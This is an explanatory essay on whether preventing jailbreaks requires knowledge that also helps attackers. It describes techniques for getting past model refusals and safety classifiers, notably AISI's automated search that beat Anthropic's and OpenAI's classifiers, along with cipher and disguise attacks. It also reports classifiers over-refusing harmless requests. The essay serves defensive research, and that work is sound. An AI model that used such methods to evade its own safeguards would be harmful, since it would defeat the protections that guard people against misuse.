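# Does preventing jailbreaks require knowledge that also makes them easier to build?

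## What "solving" and "understanding" mean here

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or working code for a cyberattack. A safeguard is any measure against misuse of a model. Developers train some safeguards into the model and run others as filters around it. They also set rules on who may use the model and monitor its use.

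One worry about jailbreak research is that preventing jailbreaks in general may require a deep understanding of why they work, and that the same understanding may help people build them. Whether this is true depends largely on what "preventing" and "understanding" mean, since each word covers several things that differ considerably in difficulty and danger.

Jailbreaks are possible because developers teach a model to decline harmful requests only after it has acquired hazardous knowledge, and this later training does not remove the knowledge. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes chemistry, microbiology and computer security. The security researcher Javier Rando, writing in 2025 on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, says the resulting models "have, and can use, hazardous knowledge".

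Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. According to *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025), developers typically combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of safe answers, with preference optimisation, which shifts it towards the answers that raters prefer. The model has also learned to follow instructions, which can conflict with its training to refuse. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, writes that jailbreaks exploit this conflict by presenting a forbidden request so that the model treats it as an ordinary one.

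The other main layer of defence is the safety classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a family of three models in July, describes a two-stage system. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on dangerous biology, chemistry or hacking and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which checks the text against OpenAI's policy and blocks replies that break it. For two of the three models, OpenAI also added classifiers that read activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. These can pause a reply midway while the system checks it. On OpenAI's deliberately hard test set, the monitoring system flagged 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers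 separately so that they will not share blind spots, and an attacker who wants harmful output from the finished product has to get past both the refusals and the classifiers.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the system's responses, as any customer does. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the model's internal states and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it, and its developer cannot recall or repair it. Safeguards have improved much less for these models. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, pointed out in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that an attacker who can change the weights can strip the safeguards out.

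### What would count as solving the problem

The modest version of solving jailbreaks is patching, in which the developer blocks the jailbreaks it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, even though safeguards as a whole are not robust. For example, according to OpenAI's card, the company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time before releasing GPT-5.6 on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, techniques that each work across a wide range of forbidden requests. With the best one it found, an attacker could complete 10.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI adjusted the safeguards, and none afterward.

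MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has built a test for this kind of success that applies publicly known jailbreaks to a system and measures how far the system's safety performance drops. A system could show no drop and still fail against the first unpublished jailbreak it faces. Rando complains that patches "do not fix the underlying vulnerabilities", so a slightly altered attack gets through again.

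A more ambitious developer tries deterrence, which means making new jailbreaks too much work for most attackers. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, putting the aim as a question: "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?" OpenAI also concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and tries to make finding them slow and expensive. It worries less about one-off jailbreaks in cybersecurity, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a fresh jailbreak for each one would mean far more work for the attacker.

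Researchers can roughly estimate such costs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-built ones against each of four leading models in July 2026. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, ranging from biological weapons to cyberattacks. Random search produced a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method produced one on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the tests, puts the cost for those two models above $14,200. It also warns that the dollar figures assume an attacker who works with FAR.AI's own tools, so they are a rough gauge of difficulty rather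 than market prices.

The most demanding meaning of "solving" is a guarantee that leaves no jailbreak for an attacker with a stated budget to find. It takes the form of a condition:

> No attacker in class A, spending at most B, obtains harmful output with probability above e.

In symbols, P(a obtains harmful output) ≤ e for every attacker a in A who uses at most B in resources. The class A defines what the attackers can see and do. It might contain customers with black-box access, or experts with the weights on their own machines. B can limit money, time or queries. The tolerated risk e applies to an attacker's whole campaign, which matters because an attacker can try many times within the limit B. Suppose a jailbreak has an attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output) of 0.1 percent. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once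 with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

The words "no attacker" are the difficulty, because a guarantee must also cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while evidence for deterrence comes from attacks that people have tried. Testing therefore cannot establish a guarantee, though it can refute one. The techniques that Timm and colleagues collected combine into more than 100 million distinct jailbreaks, and they tested only a tiny sample. Even if they had drawn 1,000 evenly from the whole pool and all had failed, about 0.3 percent of the pool, or some 300,000 jailbreaks, could still work. They also deliberately excluded every attack that adapts to the target's responses.

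Testing a model against a different attacker can reverse the verdict on it. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models on which Timm and colleagues found nothing. Yet OpenAI reports that AISI, which tested the same model before its launch, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Unlike outsiders, AISI's testers had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, which let them read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as these came in. OpenAI then worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. So the condition may well hold for someone with a public toolkit and a few thousand dollars, but a skilled team that could see the defences had little trouble breaking it. The question of whether jailbreaks are "solved" is therefore definite only when A and B are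 specified.

A system that refuses everything would also satisfy the condition, so a usable solution has to limit over-refusal, the blocking or refusing of harmless requests. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69 percent of harmless requests put into unusual image formats.

Broomfield and colleagues also define a narrower guarantee for a class of changes, such as translation, that alter a request's form but not its meaning. A safeguard solves the problem for that class if, whenever one version of a request gets a safe response, the other does too. The definition specifies exactly which inputs it covers but includes no budget or error probability. In 2025, Rando judged that worst-case robustness remained unsolved. He granted that systems had become harder to break in practice, and credited this mostly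 to the growing number of components in closed commercial products.

### Catalogue, explanation and recipe

Knowledge about jailbreaks also comes in several kinds. A catalogue is a collection of attacks that work. An explanation is an account of why they work, in terms of the model or how its developer trained it. A recipe is a procedure for building a system that resists them.

People can have one of these without the others. Rando thinks that much academic work only adds to the catalogue, because researchers compete for slightly higher attack success rates, as an earlier generation competed on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, and learn nothing new about why models fail. A developer can also follow a recipe such as "check every reply with a classifier" without having a theory of why the model gives bad replies.

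Catalogues of jailbreaks go out of date because developers patch whatever circulates widely. Timm and colleagues therefore expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly, so they built new versions using the technique behind each one. Knowledge of a technique falls between a catalogue entry and an explanation, because it is more useful than a single example but doesn't require knowing why the technique works.

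Explanations also vary in depth. Broomfield and colleagues look for attacks that a person can describe in plain words, and they explain them as a failure of safety to carry over from one form of a request to another. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) goes deeper, tracing which components inside a model a jailbreak suppresses. The worry about jailbreak research concerns this deeper understanding, and it would be much weaker if either defenders or attackers needed only the shallower kind.

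### The two premises

The claim that preventing jailbreaks also arms attackers rests on two premises:

1. A solution requires the explanation.
2. The explanation helps attackers.

Yin and colleagues come close to asserting the first premise. They write that attackers can find jailbreaks "via trial and error, while defenders lack insight into why attacks succeed", and that the main barrier to defence is a lack of mechanistic understanding. Their claim weakens the second premise, because attackers who succeed by trial and error have less to gain from an explanation than defenders do. They acknowledge that their work could serve both sides, but respond that the attacks they analysed were already public and that their intervention on the model requires white-box access.

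Broomfield and colleagues hold a milder form of the first premise, that people who understand an attack have a better chance of solving it. They also write that research on novel jailbreaks "presents potential dual-use concerns", meaning the same findings could protect people or harm them. They discount the danger for now because attackers can already use other jailbreaks, uncensored models and fine-tuning. Both teams make these arguments in short statements at the end of their papers, and neither gave the findings to attackers to measure how much faster they worked.

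The claim needs both premises, and quite different things follow when one of them fails.

| | The explanation helps attackers | The explanation does not help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **A solution requires the explanation** | The claim holds: defenders cannot solve the problem without producing knowledge that attackers can use. | Defenders have to do the research, and they can publish it freely. |
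| **A solution does not require the explanation** | Defenders can build safeguards without it, so research into causes is a risk they could avoid. | There is no conflict, and explanations are a matter of scientific interest. |

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "solving" means. It is false for patching, since a developer who has the attack and a way to block it doesn't need a theory. For deterrence, it is an empirical question, and the record of defences developers have built is direct evidence. The premise is most plausible for a guarantee, because nobody can check every possible attack, so a defender needs some general reason to believe that none of them works. But even that reason need not be about jailbreaks, since a model that never learned any chemistry cannot reveal it in response to any prompt.

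The second premise needs a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that includes one. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models and tools already provide. Explanations should be judged the same way. An explanation helps attackers only to the extent that it lets them find better jailbreaks, or find them with less effort, than they could by trial and error with the published catalogue.

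How much an explanation helps an attacker also depends on the target. Suppose a researcher explains a jailbreak and a developer uses the explanation to repair its model. The explanation may then be worthless against that model, but other developers may have repaired nothing, and an attacker can switch to their models. Timm and colleagues note that publicly described methods, already in use at rival companies, could have prevented the failures they found in Grok and Gemini. Davies reports that his team needed around 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and around five hours for others.

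Developers cannot repair open-weight models once they are released, but an attacker who can edit the weights has little need for a jailbreak or an explanation of one. The explanation would therefore help attackers most against closed models that developers could repair but have not.

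## How much an attacker needs to understand

Understanding the target means knowing why jailbreaks work on the model and what its classifiers react to. Skill at attacking means knowing what to try, how to recognise progress and how to automate the work. An explanation of jailbreaks adds to an attacker's understanding of the target, but attackers have so far relied mostly on skill.

### Trial and error

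Many early jailbreaks came from ordinary users. Role-play scripts dominated the collections that circulated online in 2023, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues note in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Writing such a script took some sense of how a chatbot responds, which anyone can get by using one.

This approach still works against refusal training. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe getting past the refusals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in November 2025 with a simple jailbreak that a person had found. Safety classifiers are much harder for people to beat. Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its models, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.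 Four of them extracted answers to the eight forbidden questions, and only one of the jailbreaks was fully universal.

Researchers began to automate the search for jailbreaks early on. Their programs differed mainly in what information they needed from the model. Some of the 2023 methods used gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the model's output, and which an attacker can compute only with the model's weights. Others used the model's confidence scores. A third group needed only the chatbot's written replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao et al., 2023) describes one such method. By then, an attacker with no more access than a paying customer could already automate the trial and error.

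Classifiers changed this by giving attackers less information. A written refusal often hints at what triggered it, whereas a block shows only that the classifier flagged something. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a post that accompanied the paper, this defeats most of the older programs. A strong classifier tends to block every variation on a forbidden request, so the program cannot distinguish a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. As of early 2026, Davies and colleagues knew of no published automated attack that had beaten Anthropic's classifiers on the requests those classifiers were built to stop, and the few known successes had come from people.

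### The result of February 2026

AISI then published an automated search whose only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each input. It produced universal jailbreaks against two deployed systems, the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had worked against its system. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had worked against its classifier without starting from a human-written jailbreak.

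The team tested the jailbreaks on detailed questions about biological misuse that were not used in the search, and scored each answer by whether it contained specific technical details. Without the attack, both systems scored zero.

| Target | Average score | Best of 50 attempts per question | Queries to develop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | about $330 |
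| The same, with basic follow-up prompting | 68% | 80.4% | same run | same run |
| OpenAI's input classifier | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | about $210 |

The averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so they overstate what a single attempt yields. The two companies' scores also come from different sets of questions, so they don't reliably show whose classifier was stronger.

Davies and colleagues learned little about their targets. Each query returned one bit, so the run against Anthropic's classifiers gathered at most 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes. The resulting text looks like random characters and words. A search run on a single forbidden question also produced jailbreaks that worked on many others, and the team lists the reason as an open question. Their paper analyzes mathematically when such a search makes progress, but the analysis treats the classifier as a device that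 answers yes or no. The team had no explanation for why these particular systems failed, either before or after beating them.

The team did have a great deal of skill. They spent months on research and development and adapted ideas from research on fooling classifiers that reveal only their final decision. That research predates today's chatbots. Plain random search made no progress even against a simple practice classifier. One of the method's two main ideas made the search about five times faster than the other idea alone. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help.

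The $330 and $210 therefore cover only the running of a finished method, at 0.05 and 0.025 cents per query, and not the salaries of the people who built it. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who would have smaller budgets and would struggle to implement an attack like this one. The result doesn't show that the classifiers fail against those attackers.

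A second caveat is that AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from banning. On ordinary accounts, so many blocked requests would probably have got the attacker banned. As an invented example, if the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed an account after 100 blocks, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. A cheap search could then become a logistical problem. The search also did not have to overcome the models' refusals, because the human-found jailbreak did that. Nor did the team test the search on classifiers whose verdicts vary strongly at random.

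### What AISI published and what it withheld

Davies and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies reproduced it with AISI and began working on countermeasures. The paper describes the core idea of the search but omits significant details of the algorithm, including refinements that make it faster and more stable. The team also withheld the code, the attack strings that work on the deployed systems, the jailbreaks found by humans and some of the follow-up prompting. To check that these omissions mattered, they watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that anyone trying this would need to do substantial further research.

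They give several reasons for publishing at all. The attack exploits general properties of machine-learning classifiers, so a company cannot eliminate it with a single fix, and people who run classifiers for other purposes need to know about it. The core idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar. The finding also suggests a specific remedy, which is to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each exchange alone.

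The argument about sophisticated attackers is the weakest of these because it doesn't cover less capable attackers who would never have had the idea. The missing details are the protection against them. The team published the principle of the attack but withheld the engineering because they judged that attackers would lack it. Their check with the engineers supports that judgement, but it measured the difficulty for people who had the incomplete paper and did not compare them with people who had never seen the paper.

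### How long experts need

Expert working time is a rough measure of how much skill a jailbreak takes. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known flaw that allowed biological misuse. On the newer one, achieving the same goal took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

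The 10-minute attack required almost no understanding of the model, since the expert only had to know that the flaw existed. The seven-hour attack is harder to interpret, but seven hours is too short to work out why a large model fails, so whatever insight the tester used must have come mostly from experience with other models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and two models are not enough to establish a steady trend.

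The increase also occurred only where developers had made an effort. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, scientific question-answering ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). Developers made attackers work harder by adding monitors and training, and by finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. Davies has watched attackers become more sophisticated each time developers did this, and expects attacks to grow more complex wherever determined people are attempting them.

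No newer results are directly comparable with this measurement. AISI's testers quickly jailbroke GPT-5.6, but they could see parts of the defence and sought help with hacking rather than biology. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the layer that human attackers have found easiest to beat, but OpenAI chose the tests, and they don't measure how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

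### Do crude jailbreaks spoil the answers?

Attackers could still depend on understanding if the jailbreaks they find by trial and error ruined the model's answers. A model that has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role while it solves a chemistry problem may get the chemistry wrong. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax and measure it on questions with known answers:

> Jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

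The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak removes, so a drop from 60 to 45 percent is a tax of 25 percent. Nikolić and colleagues defined it this way in a 2025 study, which Zhu and colleagues summarise. On the models of that time, the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90 percent. It was among the highest for jailbreaks in which a second language model rewrites the request, such as the method of Chao and colleagues. An attacker could get past the safeguards quickly and still receive an answer of little use.

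This penalty has shrunk on newer models. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers rather than academic papers. For each one, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average penalty was 33.1 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. At that setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets. An attacker can therefore make up for a clumsy jailbreak by choosing a stronger model, without understanding how either one works.

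A jailbreak that barely reduces the model's ability is still useless to the attacker if the classifier blocks the exchange, and most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some complex ciphers got 52 to 92 percent of harmful requests through, but the model lost about a third of its ability. Zhu's team also ran AISI's automated search against the deployed classifiers. The jailbreaks it produced got 92 to 100 percent of the requests through and reduced the model's ability by less than 5 percent, or about 2 percent on Opus 4.6 at full effort.

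Multiplying the share of requests that get through by the share of accuracy that remains gives a crude estimate of the share of useful answers an attacker would get. This is between 35 and 61 percent for the ciphers and at least 87 percent for the automated search. The estimate mixes harmful requests with harmless test questions, so only the size of the gap deserves much weight. Still, the automated search used almost no information about the model and barely degraded its answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added text affects the classifier but leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the addition. They also found that jailbreaks that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not degrade the answers more.

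Harder tasks are a partial exception. Across all the models, the average tax was 21.8 percent on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on those that required the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40 percent. Attackers who want help with long projects may therefore still benefit from a better-designed jailbreak. There is some second-hand evidence against this. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, writes that AISI's jailbreaks for that model supported long hacking tasks and appeared to preserve its scores on public hacking benchmarks.

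The Anthropic study covers only one company's models and assumes that results on harmless biology carry over to harmful requests. But its conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for Anthropic. The study advises developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### What an explanation could still save an attacker

Attackers don't need an explanation of why jailbreaks work, so the strong form of the second premise is false. Users got past refusal training by trial and error, and a search that used only whether each attempt was blocked got past two of the best-defended classifiers in use. The weaker form, that an explanation makes attacks easier, could still be true.

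How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what it saves. In AISI's run against Anthropic, a perfect explanation could have saved at most $330 in query fees, which would not matter to anyone able to carry out the attack. It might have shortened the months of development, because a team that knew what the classifier responds to would not have needed such an ingenious way to search without that knowledge. It might also have eliminated most of the 660,000 queries. This could be the larger benefit, because every blocked request gives the company a chance to notice the attacker, so a search that needs a few hundred attempts is far safer to run than one that needs hundreds of thousands.

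An explanation would therefore help an attacker little against a developer that judges each request alone, because blind search is already practical there. It would help more once developers follow AISI's advice and look for patterns across requests, because attackers would have to limit their attempts. Any speed-up from studying a model's internals would matter most against a company that closes an account after a few dozen blocked requests.

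## Defences built without explaining why jailbreaks work

Attacks on the best-defended systems now take far more work than they did in 2023, and developers achieved this without an explanation of why jailbreaks work. This suggests that preventing jailbreaks does not require one. The methods developers used show what they did need to know.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers begin with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content the system should permit and forbid. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives example rules for chemical weapons, which permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Writing such rules requires knowledge of weapons and ordinary chemistry, but not of why jailbreaks work.

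The team then turned the rules into training data. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for every category in the constitution. The team produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also gave the model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks. They added a large amount of harmless text and fine-tuned two classifiers on the mixture. One checks the user's input. The other reads the reply as the protected model writes it, estimates after each word or word fragment how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold.

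The team had to know which disguises people use in jailbreaks so that it could train the classifiers on many of them, but it didn't need to know why a disguise works on the model. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of disguise all generally improved the protection, so the team could make progress by adding resources.

A classifier can also block a forbidden answer regardless of how a jailbreak got the model to produce it. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the classifiers stay in place even if someone bypasses the model's refusals.

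Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was about 14 percent with refusal training alone and 0.5 percent with both classifiers added. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

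A later version, built on a smaller model with a longer list of permitted topics, was much more practical. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running it. Fewer than 5 percent of automated jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86 percent when the model had only its refusal training. The test included techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers had generalised beyond the attacks they were trained on. Human attackers were harder to stop, and four teams beat the public challenge that followed. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Two of the teams needed several separate jailbreaks to finish.

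Sharma and colleagues argue that imperfect classifiers can still stop a long project. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker who succeeds once with a universal jailbreak will probably succeed on the other steps too. The argument therefore holds only while universal jailbreaks remain hard to find.

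### A successor that reads activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that Anthropic's researchers found by continuing to attack their own system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the reply would miss the meaning. These attacks made the model less accurate. On difficult science questions, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent and another reduced it to 49 percent, relative losses (the "jailbreak tax") of 56 and 34 percent. The team expected attackers to find versions that reduced accuracy less.

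The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request that produced it. Its builders did rely on an explanation, having worked out that the old classifiers failed because each saw only half of the conversation. But this explained a flaw in the filter's design, which its engineers could easily check, rather than why the model had complied.

The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, the team used a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed while writing its reply. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

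> P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations from every layer of the model, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Such a probe needs roughly 20,000 times fewer operations per word fragment than even a small separate language model.

The probe was hard to train because each example had a single label for the whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. A naive method would teach the probe to treat innocent openings as signs of harm. The team instead averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive word fragments and gave the most weight in training to the places where its scores for harm were highest. Using activations from all layers, the probe missed about 1.4 percent of a set of recorded jailbreaks, nearly matching a classifier that needs much more computation.

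In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the model's internal states, but it does not depend on the deep understanding that the first premise calls for. The training procedure found its weights by trial and correction on labelled examples, so its builders can use it without knowing what the individual activations represent or how a jailbreak changes them.

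| System | Human red-teaming | Result against attacks | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak; 0.5% success on sampled prompts | about 44% | Higher than the improved version |
| 2025 improved version | Automated tests instead | Under 5% success, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 23.7% on top of the model's own cost |
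| 2026 production system | about 1,736 hours | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts; no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's classifier cost |

The reductions in cost and refusals are the clearest gains. The improvement in robustness is less certain because serious weaknesses were rare in every test. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as serious if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four on the new system, so chance could account for the difference.

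Professional attackers outside the bounty programme did better than the bounty hunters. They found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. AISI's automated search then beat the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that the production system guards. Anthropic had deterred most attackers but could not guarantee that the system would stop all of them.

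### Repair from a few examples

A developer can also accept that attackers will find new jailbreaks and focus on responding to them quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer could learn from a single successful attack. They gave a language model one example jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy and then imitate it for other harmful requests, producing about 1,000 variants. They fine-tuned an input classifier on these variants and on harmless requests, then adjusted its threshold so that it blocked no more harmless traffic than before.

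The team tried this on six jailbreak strategies and three language models. After one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6 percent for new attacks of the same kind. It fell by 93.6 percent for altered versions that the classifier had not seen, such as the same attack with an extra layer of encoding. Adding variants to the training data lowered the success rate across both kinds of attack, from 12 percent with the original examples alone to about 1.3 percent with the full set of variants.

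The language model's summary describes what the attacker did but doesn't explain why it worked on the target model. Knowing the technique was enough for this kind of repair.

But the test made the developer's job easier in two ways. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the event, which may be the hard part in practice. Their altered attacks were also variations on strategies that the classifier had already met. The results therefore show that one example can protect against close variations of it, but not how well the classifier would do against a new strategy. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the repair system works might design attacks to exploit it.

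Anthropic carried out a repair of this kind in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Poireault (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* on 1 July, when Fable 5 was already returning to users.

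The 99 percent figure is Anthropic's own and covers one technique. Anthropic also says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, probably because looking for a security flaw involves much of the same work as looking for an ordinary bug. An explanation of why Amazon's jailbreak worked might have allowed a narrower repair, but Anthropic closed the gap within weeks by specifying what the model should not do.

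### The safety margin

Anthropic relies heavily on a safety margin, which means deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above a threshold. A clearly harmful request scores 90, but a jailbreak disguises it well enough to lower the score by 25 points, to 65. A threshold of 70 would let the request through, but a threshold of 40 would block it. With the lower threshold, the same disguise would still get a request that normally scores 60 through, but that request was unlikely to do much harm. The drawback is that the classifier now blocks every undisguised request scoring between 40 and 70.

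A margin like this protects against weak disguises, including ones nobody has invented yet, and the developer doesn't need to know how any of them work. It does much less against strong disguises, because an automated search that runs until the classifier's output label changes can push the score below any threshold that still leaves the model useful.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk tasks that both attackers and professional testers perform; low-risk tasks that mostly help defenders; and harmless uses, such as fixing known bugs. For Fable 5, the company aims to block the first two groups, and it also blocks a large share of the low-risk tasks as a safety margin.

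The margin was wider than in any earlier Anthropic release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" got a user moved to a weaker model. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85 percent. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on it, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

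Anthropic made this improvement by describing more precisely what it wanted to block. This is difficult because legitimate work can resemble harmful work. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom, and some vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. In cybersecurity, a criminal and a tester hired by the target can make the same request, and even a complete theory of jailbreaks would not help the developer tell them apart. Much of the expertise behind a good classifier is therefore about biology, hacking and the people who do them.

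### Removing the knowledge

Classifiers are meant to stop a jailbroken model from outputting harmful information. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning that information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the pre-training text. An attacker might still jailbreak such a model, but the model would have little harmful information to output.

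The filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, and a simple search set aside any training document containing at least two of those terms. More than 90 percent of documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then read the rest and return those it judged harmless. The entire process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. The team also tested a simpler version that discarded every document the search had set aside, about 8 percent of the pre-training collection.

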